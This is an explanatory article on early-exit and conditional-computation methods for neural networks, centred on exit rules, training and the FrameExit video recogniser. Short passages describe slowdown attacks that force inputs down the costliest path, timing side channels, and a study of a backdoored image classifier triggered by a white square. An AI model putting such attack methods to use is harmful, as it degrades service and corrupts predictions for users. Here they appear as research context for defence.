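# Early exit and conditional computation in neural networks for video recognition

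## Why should a network do less work on some inputs than on others?

Early exit saves computation in a neural network that processes an input in steps, by stopping after any step whose answer already looks reliable. It is a form of conditional computation, in which only part of a network runs, depending on the input. A static network, by contrast, performs the same operations on every input. Researchers first explored early exit mainly for image classification and have since applied it to language models and to video recognition, the task of naming the action shown in a clip.

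Doing less work on some inputs makes sense only if inputs differ in difficulty. One frame is usually enough to recognise windsurfing, while telling a sneeze from a yawn requires seeing how the face moves. In *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025) trace early-exit research back to the assumption that examples vary a lot in complexity, so a network large enough for the hardest of them is larger than most of them need.

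### Layers, probabilities and operations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights (numbers that training has set), and passes the result to the next layer. For an image, the first list is simply the colour values of the pixels. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, group the layers into blocks and write a network of *b* blocks as a composition of functions:

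f(x) = f_b( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

Here x is the input, and each block works on the output of the block before it. In computer vision the chain usually has two parts, a backbone and a head (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Computation-efficient Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). The backbone turns the raw image or frame into features, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The head turns the features into an answer to the particular question.

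A classifier is a network that assigns a probability to each of a set of classes, with the probabilities adding up to 1. It might give a clip 0.90 for windsurfing, 0.07 for surfing and 0.03 for all other classes combined. If the figures were instead 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, windsurfing would still rank first, but only by a small margin. Many exit rules use this difference between a peaked and a flat set of probabilities. But the network computes these probabilities itself, and it can give 0.90 to the wrong class.

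Training uses a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for a single labelled example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.90 and about 2.3 when it is 0.10. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples. Early exit saves computation during inference, when the trained network runs on new inputs.

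The computation needed for inference is usually measured in GFLOPs, or billions of floating-point operations. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) defines an operation as one addition or multiplication. ResNet-50, an image network that many video systems use as their backbone, needs 4.12 GFLOPs for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to *FrameExit* (Ghodrati, Ehteshami Bejnordi and Habibian, 2021). However, computer vision papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while hardware manufacturers count two, according to *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). By the manufacturers' count, ResNet-50 would need roughly 8.2 GFLOPs. FLOPs with a small s are an amount of work, while FLOPS with a capital S are a speed, measured in operations per second.

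Counting operations has the advantage that the count does not depend on the machine, but for the same reason it does not show how long a network takes to run on a particular device. *Hardware Aware Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search using Representation Similarity Metric* (2023) compared networks on several small devices and found that the same network took different times on different devices. Networks built to the larger of two operation budgets ran faster on a Pixel 3 phone than networks with less than half that budget did on a Raspberry Pi 4. A saving in GFLOPs is a saving in arithmetic, so any saving in time or battery charge has to be measured separately.

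### Why video is expensive, and how much of it repeats

A simple way to recognise an action in a video is to pass its frames one by one through an image backbone and combine the features, but the computation grows with the number of frames. Processing ten frames with ResNet-50 takes 41.2 GFLOPs. The average video in ActivityNet, a collection of videos in 200 action classes, lasts 167 seconds. At 25 frames a second, it would have nearly 4,200 frames and take about 17,000 GFLOPs to process.

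According to *No frame left behind* (Liu, Pintea and colleagues, 2021), training deep networks on every frame is computationally infeasible when an action develops over hundreds of frames, so a common workaround is to sample a small number of frames at even intervals. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) reports that these samples can still contain up to around 100 frames, many of them showing repetitive motion that a few informative frames would have captured.

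Video repeats itself because cameras record much faster than scenes change. Consecutive frames "differ only in minor spatial details" (*CacheFlow*, 2025). In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) searched each video for a small set of frames that would, on its own, keep a trained recogniser's probability for its predicted class within 10% of the original value. Copies of the retained frames filled the gaps, so the network still received a clip of the expected length. On UCF101, a collection of 101 kinds of human action, the network MC3-18 scored 0.84 with an average of 1.1 distinct frames per video, against 0.85 with all 16. Videos in the Something-Something collection are harder to reduce this way because their labels describe what a hand does to an object ("pretending to put something into something"), whatever the object is. On that collection, the network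 TimeSformer needed 2.8 frames out of 8 to keep its accuracy of 0.48.

These numbers are optimistic for any real system. The search had access to the whole video before it picked the frames, and it ran the network 135 times for a 16-frame clip. It shows how few frames hold the evidence, but a network that has to choose frames as it goes, without having seen the rest, will generally need more.

People also rely on frame order more for some actions than for others. In *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues showed volunteers videos with the frames in scrambled order, alternating between the left and right half of the screen so that no impression of motion could form. The volunteers then picked the action from a list of 5 to 15 similar ones. The experiment identified only 50 of 574 classes as needing the frames in order: 32 of the 400 in Kinetics, which covers everyday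 human actions, and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. These include styles of skiing and dancing, where clothes and background look much alike, and facial actions such as sneezing.

Apart from some classes added because viewers often confused them with others, an action made that list only if scrambling its frames reduced recognition by more than 40 percentage points in Kinetics, or 60 in Something-Something. Many actions outside the list may therefore still be somewhat harder to recognize out of order. Viewers also saw every frame, so the test measured the effect of frame order, not directly that of frame count. Still, both studies suggest that any fixed number of frames will be too many for some actions, such as bowling, and quite possibly too few for others, such as sneezing.

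### Static networks and conditional computation

A static network cannot do less work on easier inputs. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example from language models. A model with 28 layers runs all 28 for each piece of text it produces, so the word "the" in a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. An operating system, by contrast, contains millions of lines of code but runs only a handful of them at any given moment, as Scardapane and colleagues observe.

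Established methods such as pruning (removing weights that matter little) and quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits) reduce the computation a static network needs for every input alike. Montello and colleagues object that such methods don't account for the differences between inputs, but an engineer can compress a network first and then add exits.

Conditional computation makes the amount or choice of work depend on the input. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives an early formulation, in which the network activates only some of its units "in an input-dependent fashion". Dropout, a common training technique, also switches units off, but the paper classes it as unconditional because it does so at random, regardless of the input.

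The survey by Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Dynamic Neural Networks*, sorts the many designs by what they leave out, and the main forms are these:

- Early exit ends the chain at some block and returns the answer available there, so that an input leaving at block 3 of 12 never touches blocks 4 to 12.
- Layer skipping leaves out individual blocks in the middle and carries on to the end, while channel skipping runs every layer but computes only some of its channels, the parallel sets of features inside a layer.
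- A mixture of experts holds many sub-networks side by side, and a small router picks the few that will process a given input.
- Input selection runs the network on only part of the input, such as certain regions of an image or certain frames of a video.

Mixtures of experts are the best-known example of conditional computation today. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes the main present use of conditional computation as letting a model hold many more parameters than it activates for any one input. The router usually picks the same number of experts every time, so the path varies between inputs but the amount of computation hardly does. With early exit, the amount of computation varies too. FrameExit, the video recogniser that Ghodrati and colleagues built at Qualcomm AI Research, applies early exit to video by taking in up to ten frames, one at a time, and can stop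 after any of them.

Stopping early can improve accuracy as well as save computation. A network classifies some easy inputs correctly after a few blocks but gets them wrong in its final output, which researchers call overthinking.

### The average cost and what it leaves out

Since inputs leave at different points, the cost of an early-exit network is an average. Suppose there are *K* exits, counting the end of the network as the last. Let c₁ be the cost of everything up to and including the first exit, c₂ the cost up to the second, and so on, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of inputs that leave at each. Then

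average cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_K c_K

Any estimate of the computation saved by exiting early has to include the computation used to check whether an answer is ready. For language models, Kaplan considers this check a real obstacle because it involves a large matrix multiplication over the whole vocabulary.

A network might have three exits, reached after 2, 5 and 10 units of computation. If 60% of inputs leave at the first exit, 25% at the second and 15% at the last, the average is 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.95 units per input. Without early exits, every input would take 10 units, about 2.5 times as much.

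The same ratio limits how much an attacker can increase average computation by targeting only the exits. Preventing every input from leaving early raises the average by a factor of 2.5. The increase can be larger for a single input, since one that would have left at the first exit goes from 2 units to 10.

The average of 3.95 units depends on the network's usual inputs as well as the network itself. If the same network receives a harder mix, with 20% leaving at the first exit, 30% at the second and half going to the end, the average rises to 6.9 units and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Some inputs may still need the full computation. In FrameExit, if none of the exit rules is met, the last classifier answers after all ten frames. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker may remove the savings by steering inputs onto the path that uses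 the most computation. In some cases the network then uses more computation than the corresponding static network, because the static network has no exits to evaluate.

### Inputs made to misbehave

Hard inputs can occur by chance, but an attacker can also create them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a network's behaviour. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) made the phenomenon widely known by reporting that changes too faint for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case".

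To compute such a change, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The change is small in the sense that the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original image x and the altered image x̃ stays below some limit. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of two panda images that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly. An attacker can use the same procedure to change how much computation the network does by replacing the loss with a measure of how soon the network stops.

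Security researchers classify attacks by the harm they do. Integrity attacks make a system give wrong answers. Availability attacks keep other users from getting timely and reliable service, as defined in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They include slowdown attacks, also called energy-latency or sponge attacks, which make inference take more time or energy. Gu and colleagues stress that these attacks may leave the prediction unchanged, so a check on accuracy alone can miss them. Confidentiality attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues classify under privacy, extract information that should have stayed private. When a network's running time varies with its input, an attacker may be able to infer such information by measuring that time (a timing side channel), without slowing the network down.

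## How does a network decide that it can stop?

Early exit grew out of a technique for training deep networks. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A conventional network has a loss only at its end, so the gradient must pass back through every layer, and in the deep networks of the early 2010s it often shrank to almost nothing on the way. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) attached classifiers to hidden layers and added their losses to the loss at the output, so that early layers received a correction directly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method had an error rate of 9.78%, against 10.41% for the best earlier network. The extra classifiers were used only in training, and the finished network still ran every layer on every image. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Lee,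 Xie and colleagues, 2025) later listed early exit among the technique's benefits.

*BranchyNet*, a 2016 design (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), added side branches to three existing image networks. Each branch ended in a classifier that stayed in place after training and served as an exit, where the network could give its answer. LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, classified 94% of test images at the first exit and ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor, with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet gained less on CIFAR-10. It ran 1.9 times as fast, about 45% of the images still went through the whole network, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

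*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced MSDNet, an architecture designed from the start for early exits. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, MSDNet reached about 75% accuracy at an average of 1.7 GFLOPs per image, about 6 percentage points more than a ResNet with the same compute budget.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) showed in *Shallow-Deep Networks* how to add exits to ordinary networks, even after training, by freezing the existing weights and training only the new classifiers. They placed six exits, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation. Training the exits and the network together worked better. The image network VGG-16, trained this way, matched its original accuracy on CIFAR-10 (93.2% against 93.1%) with at most half the computation. On Tiny ImageNet,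 a harder dataset with 200 classes, its accuracy fell by about two percentage points under the same computation limit.

These four designs are old and use small networks by today's standards. But most early-exit methods still stop when confidence passes a threshold, according to *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025).

### Exit rules

The simplest rule is to stop when the largest probability in the output exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the network stops if the output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) but continues if it is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). MSDNet and Shallow-Deep Networks use this rule. If no exit is confident enough, Shallow-Deep Networks return the most confident answer from any exit, even an early one.

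BranchyNet uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −( p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C )

Here C is the number of classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. For (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the three terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, which sum to 0.39. For (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), they are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, which sum to 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. The network stops when entropy is *below* the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it stops on the first input and sends the second to the next exit. Because the maximum grows with the number of classes (it is 5.3 for 200 classes), a threshold that suits one task may be useless for another.

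Top probability and entropy usually agree, but not always. Suppose a network with nine classes gives one input probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and zero for the rest, and gives a second input 0.60 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other eight. The top probability is the same, but the entropies are 0.67 and 1.50, so an entropy threshold of 1.0 would stop only the first input. Han and colleagues also list a rule based on the margin between the two highest scores, which would favour the second input because its margin is 0.55, compared with 0.20 for the first. These rules measure confidence differently, so the choice of rule affects which inputs leave early.

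*BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule called patience, which is based on agreement between successive exits, regardless of the size of the probabilities. A counter goes up by one whenever an exit predicts the same class as the exit before it and returns to zero whenever the class changes. The computation stops when the counter reaches a set number *t*. With *t* = 2, a network whose exits predict surfing, windsurfing, windsurfing and windsurfing stops at the fourth exit.

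Zhou and colleagues tested the rule mainly on ALBERT, a compact 12-layer language model, with a classifier added after each layer. With *t* = 6, the model ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 80.4 to 80.9. Very large savings were impossible because *t* = 6 requires seven agreeing answers, so no input could leave before layer 7. On the small images of CIFAR-100, the rule raised the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet from 68.6% to 69.1% and made it 1.22 times as fast, while a top-probability rule reached 68.8% and made it 1.32 times as fast.

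The argument for patience is that several classifiers are less likely to all be wrong than a single one is. For a two-class task, Zhou and colleagues calculate that if each of 12 internal classifiers errs 20% of the time and the final one 10%, a patience of 4 or more improves accuracy. Their proof multiplies the error rates, which assumes that the classifiers err independently. Real exits share most of their layers and will often make the same mistake, so the calculation overstates the benefit.

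Agreement made the model harder to fool. Under TextFooler, an automated attack designed to make text classifiers give wrong answers, ALBERT's accuracy on one dataset fell to 5.5%, compared with 9.2% when it used a top-probability rule and 19.3% when it used patience. The experiment did not test attacks designed to make the model run longer.

A learned exit gate is a small trained module that replaces the fixed formula. It takes in the features or probabilities at an exit and outputs stop or continue. Teerapittayanon and colleagues had already suggested a small network at each exit to predict whether the answer there was correct. A gate can learn patterns that no simple formula captures, such as a pair of classes that an early exit often confuses. FrameExit uses such gates.

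### Training several exits at once

The usual way to train a network with *K* exits is to add up their losses:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

Each L is the cross-entropy at one exit, and each w is the weight on that exit's loss. During training, every example contributes to the loss at every exit, so none exits early.

Because the exits share layers, training that improves one can harm another. When Huang and colleagues added a single early classifier to a ResNet and gave both losses equal weight, the accuracy of the final classifier fell by up to 7%, with larger drops for earlier exits. They attribute this to the early classifier pushing the first layers towards features that are useful immediately, at the expense of information that later layers need. Montello and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of gradients. The gradients from two exits may push a shared weight in opposite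 directions, and the combined update then works poorly for both.

A second problem with early exits is that the first layers of an image network detect fine detail such as edges, while recognising a whole object requires coarse features that normally appear only in later layers. MSDNet computes features at several scales from the first layer on, and its classifiers use only the coarsest scale. It also connects each layer directly to all later ones, so that later layers can recover information that the layers in between discarded because of an early exit.

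Some experiments found no harm. Lee and colleagues considered the possibility in 2014 and saw no sign of it. When Kaya and colleagues trained VGG-16 together with its exits, the sixth exit reached 63.1% on Tiny ImageNet, against 58.6% for the original network. The weights may explain part of the difference. Kaya and colleagues began with a weight of 0.01 for every internal exit and gradually raised it to the exit's share of the total computation, so the weights on early exits stayed small. Teerapittayanon and colleagues instead favored the early exit in a simplified AlexNet, an older image network. A weight of 1.0 on the early exit and 0.3 on the last gave 1% more accuracy than equal weights. No setting seems to work for every network.

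Another difficulty is a mismatch between training and use. The last classifier trains on all examples, but in use it receives only those that earlier exits pass on, which are mostly hard. Montello and colleagues describe several remedies that give each exit's loss more weight on the examples likely to exit there.

Engineers set the thresholds after training, using held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to adjust the weights. Networks tend to be more confident on examples they have trained on, so a threshold chosen on those would be too strict for new data. Fewer inputs would leave early, and the average computation per input would exceed the target.

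Huang and colleagues derive the thresholds from a computation budget. They assume that an input reaching any exit has the same probability *q* of leaving there, so the share leaving at exit *k* is proportional to (1 − q)^(k−1) q. They then choose *q* so that the average computation per input meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 4 units per input in the earlier example, which has exits after 2, 5 and 10 units. With q = 0.5, the shares are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the average is (4 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 10) / 7 = 4 units. The first threshold is therefore set so that four sevenths of the held-out images leave at the first exit, and the second so that two thirds of the remaining images leave at the second.

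This procedure needs no labels, except to measure how exiting early affects accuracy, because the number of inputs that exit early depends on the network's confidence and not on whether its predictions are correct. The thresholds keep computation within the budget only on average, so a single input can exceed it.

### Training a yes-or-no decision

Learned gates are harder to train than fixed thresholds are to set, because the gradient of a stop decision doesn't show which way to move the gate's weights. Suppose a gate computes a score from the features and stops when the score is above zero. If a small change to the weights raises the score from 1.30 to 1.31, the gate still stops and the network gives the same answer, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The decision changes only at a score of exactly zero, where it jumps and the gradient is undefined.

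Policy-gradient reinforcement learning gets around this by making the decision random during training. The gate outputs a probability of stopping, the system draws stop or continue at random with that probability, and a reward scores the result. The weights then move in the direction

reward × gradient of ln(probability of the action taken)

which over many trials makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This works because the probability varies smoothly with the weights even though the action does not. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer minus 0.05 for each unit of computation. Stopping after 2 units would then earn 0.9 if the answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong, while a correct answer after 10 units would earn 0.5. If the full network is always right, stopping pays when the early answer has more than a 60% chance of being correct. A higher price per unit would lower that figure,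 so the designer's choice of reward largely determines how eager the gate is to stop. Han and colleagues point to the design of the reward as a main difficulty, and also to the cost of training, which may take separate stages for the backbone, the gate and a final joint adjustment.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the hard choice with a soft one. The gate produces a score for stopping, s₁, and a score for continuing, s₂. Training adds random noise, g₁ and g₂, from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and computes

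stop = exp((s₁ + g₁)/T) / [ exp((s₁ + g₁)/T) + exp((s₂ + g₂)/T) ]

T is a temperature that controls how close the result comes to a yes or no. If the noisy scores are 1.0 and 0.5, the value is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.993 at T = 0.1. The value changes smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through the gate, and the noise makes the gate try both options. After training, the gate picks the option with the higher score. A high temperature gives steady gradients but trains the network on intermediate values that don't occur in use. Lowering the temperature brings the values closer to the final yes-or-no decisions, but the gradients are then often close to zero. Han and colleagues report that such methods take longer to converge and can be sensitive to the temperature.

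With either method, the training objective has to penalize computation, because a gate trained for accuracy alone would rarely learn to stop. Other methods avoid the discrete decision. FrameExit trains its gates on automatically generated stop-or-continue labels. One design that Montello and colleagues describe blends the answer at each exit with the answer at the next during training, then converts the blending weight into a yes-or-no decision afterwards.

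### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues use "overthinking" for any case in which a network reaches the right answer before its final layer. Often this only wastes computation. In their experiments, the network's full depth was unnecessary for 95% of images in CIFAR-10, 81% in CIFAR-100 and 69% in Tiny ImageNet.

Sometimes, though, later layers replace a correct early prediction with a wrong one. This happened to 4% of images in CIFAR-10, 13% in CIFAR-100 and 14% in Tiny ImageNet, and accounted for up to half of a network's errors. In one example, the first exit recognised a banana from its overall shape, but the final classifier, influenced by the exposed top of the fruit, labelled it ice cream.

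At least one of VGG-16's seven classifiers was correct on 75% of Tiny ImageNet images, while the last classifier alone was correct on 59%. The 16-point difference is an upper limit on the accuracy an exit rule could add, and no real rule will reach it. When a network's predictions switch between two plausible classes, at least one classifier is likely to be right, but picking it out requires knowing the answer. When later layers overturned a correct answer, confidence in that answer had averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. A confidence rule therefore tends to pass these images on to the later layers that misclassify them. Even so, early exits raised accuracy by up to 8% over the original networks.

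An attacker can also cause overthinking. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, that made it label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On these images, the fourth exit was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. Early exits with a confidence threshold of 0.8 restored accuracy to 84%. But this backdoor was designed for a network without exits, and an attacker who expected exits could try to corrupt the early layers too.

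### Confidence and correctness

All the threshold rules use confidence as a sign that an answer is correct, but it is only a rough one. The final classifier of VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.93 when it was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Nearly a quarter of its wrong answers (980 of 4,135) had a higher probability than the average correct one. Zhou and colleagues found that on one language task the entropy of ALBERT's answers kept falling through all 12 layers, which the entropy rule counts as growing confidence, even though the error rate began to rise after the tenth.

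A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An overconfident exit releases too many wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it may release answers at 0.9 confidence that are right only 75% of the time. An underconfident exit passes on inputs that it has already classified correctly, and the later layers process them needlessly. Exits in the same network can be miscalibrated in different directions, so the same threshold may be too lax at one and too strict at another.

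Many researchers have tried to improve early exit by calibrating every exit, but Kubaty and colleagues argue that this is not enough. A classifier for two equally common classes that always answers 50% is calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for every input and so cannot help decide which inputs should stop. If every exit instead gave the exact probability of each class for each input, all the exits would be identical, and only the one that needs the least computation would be worth keeping. They show that later exits are useful because each can tell apart inputs that earlier exits lumped together, which calibrating the exits one by one does not guarantee.

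Some inputs are also futile, meaning that no exit classifies them correctly. A calibrated network correctly assigns them low confidence, so it runs to the last exit without getting a right answer. In the VGG-16 experiment on Tiny ImageNet, 25% of images were misclassified at every exit. Kubaty and colleagues train a correction that takes into account whether later exits are likely to do better and how much computation reaching them would take. Across several benchmarks, it gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than calibration did. I expect calibrated probabilities to remain useful for warning users that an answer is doubtful, because exiting early with a wrong answer saves computation but gives no such warning.

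### Transformers and language models

Most recent language models and many image recognisers are transformers, which split their input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and pass them through a stack of similar layers. Every layer outputs tokens of the same size, so all the exits can use the same classifier design, or even share a single classifier. But the early layers of image transformers tend to produce weak features, and Montello and colleagues describe methods for training the early exits to imitate the last one. The number of layers used can also vary within an image. In one 2023 model that labels every region of a picture, easy patches exit early while difficult ones continue through more layers.

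*DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied BranchyNet's entropy rule to BERT, a language model from Google, and saved up to about 40% of inference time with little loss of quality. These savings can shrink when inputs are processed in batches, as they usually are, because a batch is finished only when its slowest input is. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls this a main drawback, since getting the full speed-up often means handling one input at a time.

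Early exit also seems to save less computation in newer models. A model that generates text can exit at a different layer for each token, and *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compared how well successive generations of models suit this. Newer generations suited it less because fewer of their layers were redundant. The paper cites better training recipes, larger datasets and changes in architecture, which can move useful work into later layers. Each check for whether to exit also requires a calculation over the model's whole vocabulary, so the checks may use more computation than exiting early saves.

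How a model was trained also matters. Patience improved ALBERT's scores but slightly lowered BERT's. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's middle layers were never connected to an output during their original training.

Kubaty and colleagues also mention recent uses of early exit in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models usually save computation by ending the written reasoning once the answer stops changing, while every token still passes through all the layers. An exit rule can work on any sequence of steps that yields a usable answer along the way, including the frames of a video.

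## How does FrameExit choose how many frames to process?

FrameExit places its exits between frames, rather than between layers as in the image networks described above. Each frame it processes runs through the whole backbone. Ghodrati and colleagues set a limit of T = 10 frames and put a classifier after each one, so the system can answer after any of them.

With ResNet-50 as the backbone, each frame adds about 4.12 GFLOPs, so the average computation per video is about 4.12 GFLOPs times the average number of frames processed. The limit is ten frames because, in trials with 4, 8, 10 and 16 frames, accuracy stopped improving after ten. The design also works with other backbones, such as X3D-S, a video network that takes in 13 small frames at once, so each step covers a short snippet.

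### A fixed order of frames

FrameExit processes the middle frame of the video, then the first, then the last. It then takes the midpoint of each half, the midpoint of each quarter, and so on, so each round samples the video more finely.

The supplement by Ghodrati and colleagues gives the algorithm for ordering the frames. For ten evenly spaced frames numbered 1 to 10, it starts with 5, 1 and 10. It then splits the range at 5 and adds the midpoints of the two parts, 3 and 7, rounding down where necessary. Splitting the range into four parts adds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and splitting it into eight adds only 9. The full order is 5, 1, 10, 3, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. Applied to all the frames of a 167-second video, the same algorithm would pick moments at about 83, 0, 167, 42, 125, 21, 63, 104, 146 and 10 seconds.

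This order depends only on the length of the video, but the video's content affects how many frames FrameExit processes.

The wide spacing helps the early classifiers. In playing order, the third classifier would have frames only from the opening of the video, while in FrameExit's order it has frames from the middle and both ends. On ActivityNet, FrameExit's order achieved a mean average precision (mAP, an accuracy score averaged over the classes) of 76.1%, compared with 73.7% for playing order, and used slightly less computation. Ghodrati and colleagues suspect that early classifiers learn less during training in playing order because they never get frames from across the whole video.

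The drawback of this order is that the last frame of the video comes third, so the recording has to be complete before the system can use it. *Stop or Forward* (2023), which presents a recogniser that skips layers, also describes FrameExit as processing frames non-sequentially. Recognising an action while it is happening would require a different order and would probably lose some accuracy. *MistExit* (2026) describes a system for live video that decides when it has enough frames of someone carrying out a step of a procedure to judge whether the step went wrong.

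### From frames to a clip representation

The backbone turns each frame into features separately, without reference to the other frames. Ghodrati and colleagues write the backbone as Φ and the frame taken at step t as x_t. A pooling function Ψ then merges the new features with the summary of all earlier frames:

z_t = Ψ( z_(t−1), Φ(x_t) )

The result, z_t, is the clip representation, a single list of numbers that summarizes all the frames so far. For the first frame, it is that frame's features. Each update needs only the previous clip representation and the new frame, so the system never has to rerun the backbone on earlier frames.

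Ψ could be an average, a maximum or a small network. FrameExit normally uses the maximum, taken separately for each number in the list. If z₁ is (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and the features of the second frame are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), then z₂ is (0.5, 0.9, 0.1). A feature that was strong in any frame stays strong in the summary, even if every later frame lacks it. This helps when the most informative object is visible only briefly, but it also keeps misleading features in the summary.

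Pooling features worked much better than pooling predictions. When Ghodrati and colleagues had each classifier use only its own frame and then averaged the predictions, mAP on ActivityNet fell to 67.8%. For HVU, a dataset whose videos can each have many labels for objects, scenes and actions, they replaced max pooling with average pooling because it gave better results.

Max pooling and average pooling both discard the order of the frames, so the same ten frames in reverse would produce the same z₁₀. With an image backbone such as ResNet-50, which processes single frames, FrameExit therefore has little information for distinguishing actions that differ only in the order of events, such as opening and closing a door. Ghodrati and colleagues suggest that results don't improve beyond ten frames because image backbones have a limited capacity to use information about time. X3D-S can detect some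 motion within each snippet, but the pooling still discards the order of the snippets.

### The classifier and the gate

At each step t, the clip representation z_t goes to two small modules. The classifier f_t turns z_t into class probabilities, and the exit gate g_t determines whether the system returns that prediction or takes another frame.

The gate receives z_t together with z_(t−1), the summary before the latest frame arrived, so it can compare the two to measure how much the new frame changed the summary. Suppose the middle frame of a video shows a sail on the water, and the next frame shows a car park. The latest summary alone might seem strong enough to justify stopping, but a large difference between the summaries suggests that the rest of the video may show something else. Ghodrati and colleagues say they supply both because disagreement between them can prevent a confident but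 wrong exit. The patience rule described earlier also relies on agreement between successive steps, but it compares predicted classes, while FrameExit's gate compares features and learns from examples what counts as agreement. The first gate receives only z₁, so it can't make this comparison.

The gate passes each summary through two layers of 64 units, using the same weights for both summaries. It then joins the two results, reduces them to a single score and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. *Gated-ViGAT* (Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris, 2023), a later video recogniser that trains its gates by FrameExit's method, stops when this number exceeds 0.5.

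A gate this small adds almost no computation. FrameExit's backbone ends in a layer of 4,096 units. If the summaries have that many numbers, one gate decision takes roughly half a million multiplications, about 1/8,000 of the computation needed to run ResNet-50 on a frame. A classifier for 200 classes adds fewer than a million multiplications.

In an invented example, the system runs the middle frame of a windsurfing video through the backbone, and the first classifier gives windsurfing a probability of 0.97. The first gate outputs 0.3, so the system fetches the opening frame, which shows people carrying boards across a beach. This frame changes the summary a lot, and the second gate outputs 0.4. The system then fetches the closing frame, which shows the sail again and hardly changes the summary. The third gate outputs 0.8, so the system stops and returns the third classifier's answer. It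 has used about 12.4 GFLOPs, and the backbone has not processed the other seven frames. If no gate had triggered an exit, the system would have returned the tenth classifier's answer. The tenth gate has no practical effect because no frames remain.

### Two losses

FrameExit has one loss for the backbone and classifiers and another for the gates. The classification loss averages the losses of all ten classifiers:

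L_cls = (1/T) × [ ℓ(f₁(z₁), y) + ℓ(f₂(z₂), y) + … + ℓ(f_T(z_T), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, and ℓ is cross-entropy for videos with a single label. If a video can have several labels, ℓ is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Every classifier has equal weight. The conflict between exits that causes problems in image networks should be milder here, because all ten classifiers use the last layer of the same backbone, so early layers don't have to produce finished features.

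To keep the gates from always asking for more frames, Ghodrati and colleagues give each one a target for every training video, called a pseudo-label because the training procedure generates it and no person writes it down. The pseudo-label is 1, meaning stop, if the classifier at that step has a small enough loss, and 0, meaning continue, otherwise:

pseudo-label at step t = 1 if ℓ(f_t(z_t), y) ≤ ε_t, and 0 if not

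The gate loss is the average binary cross-entropy between the gates' outputs and their pseudo-labels. If a gate outputs 0.8, its loss is 0.22 when the pseudo-label is 1 and 1.61 when it is 0.

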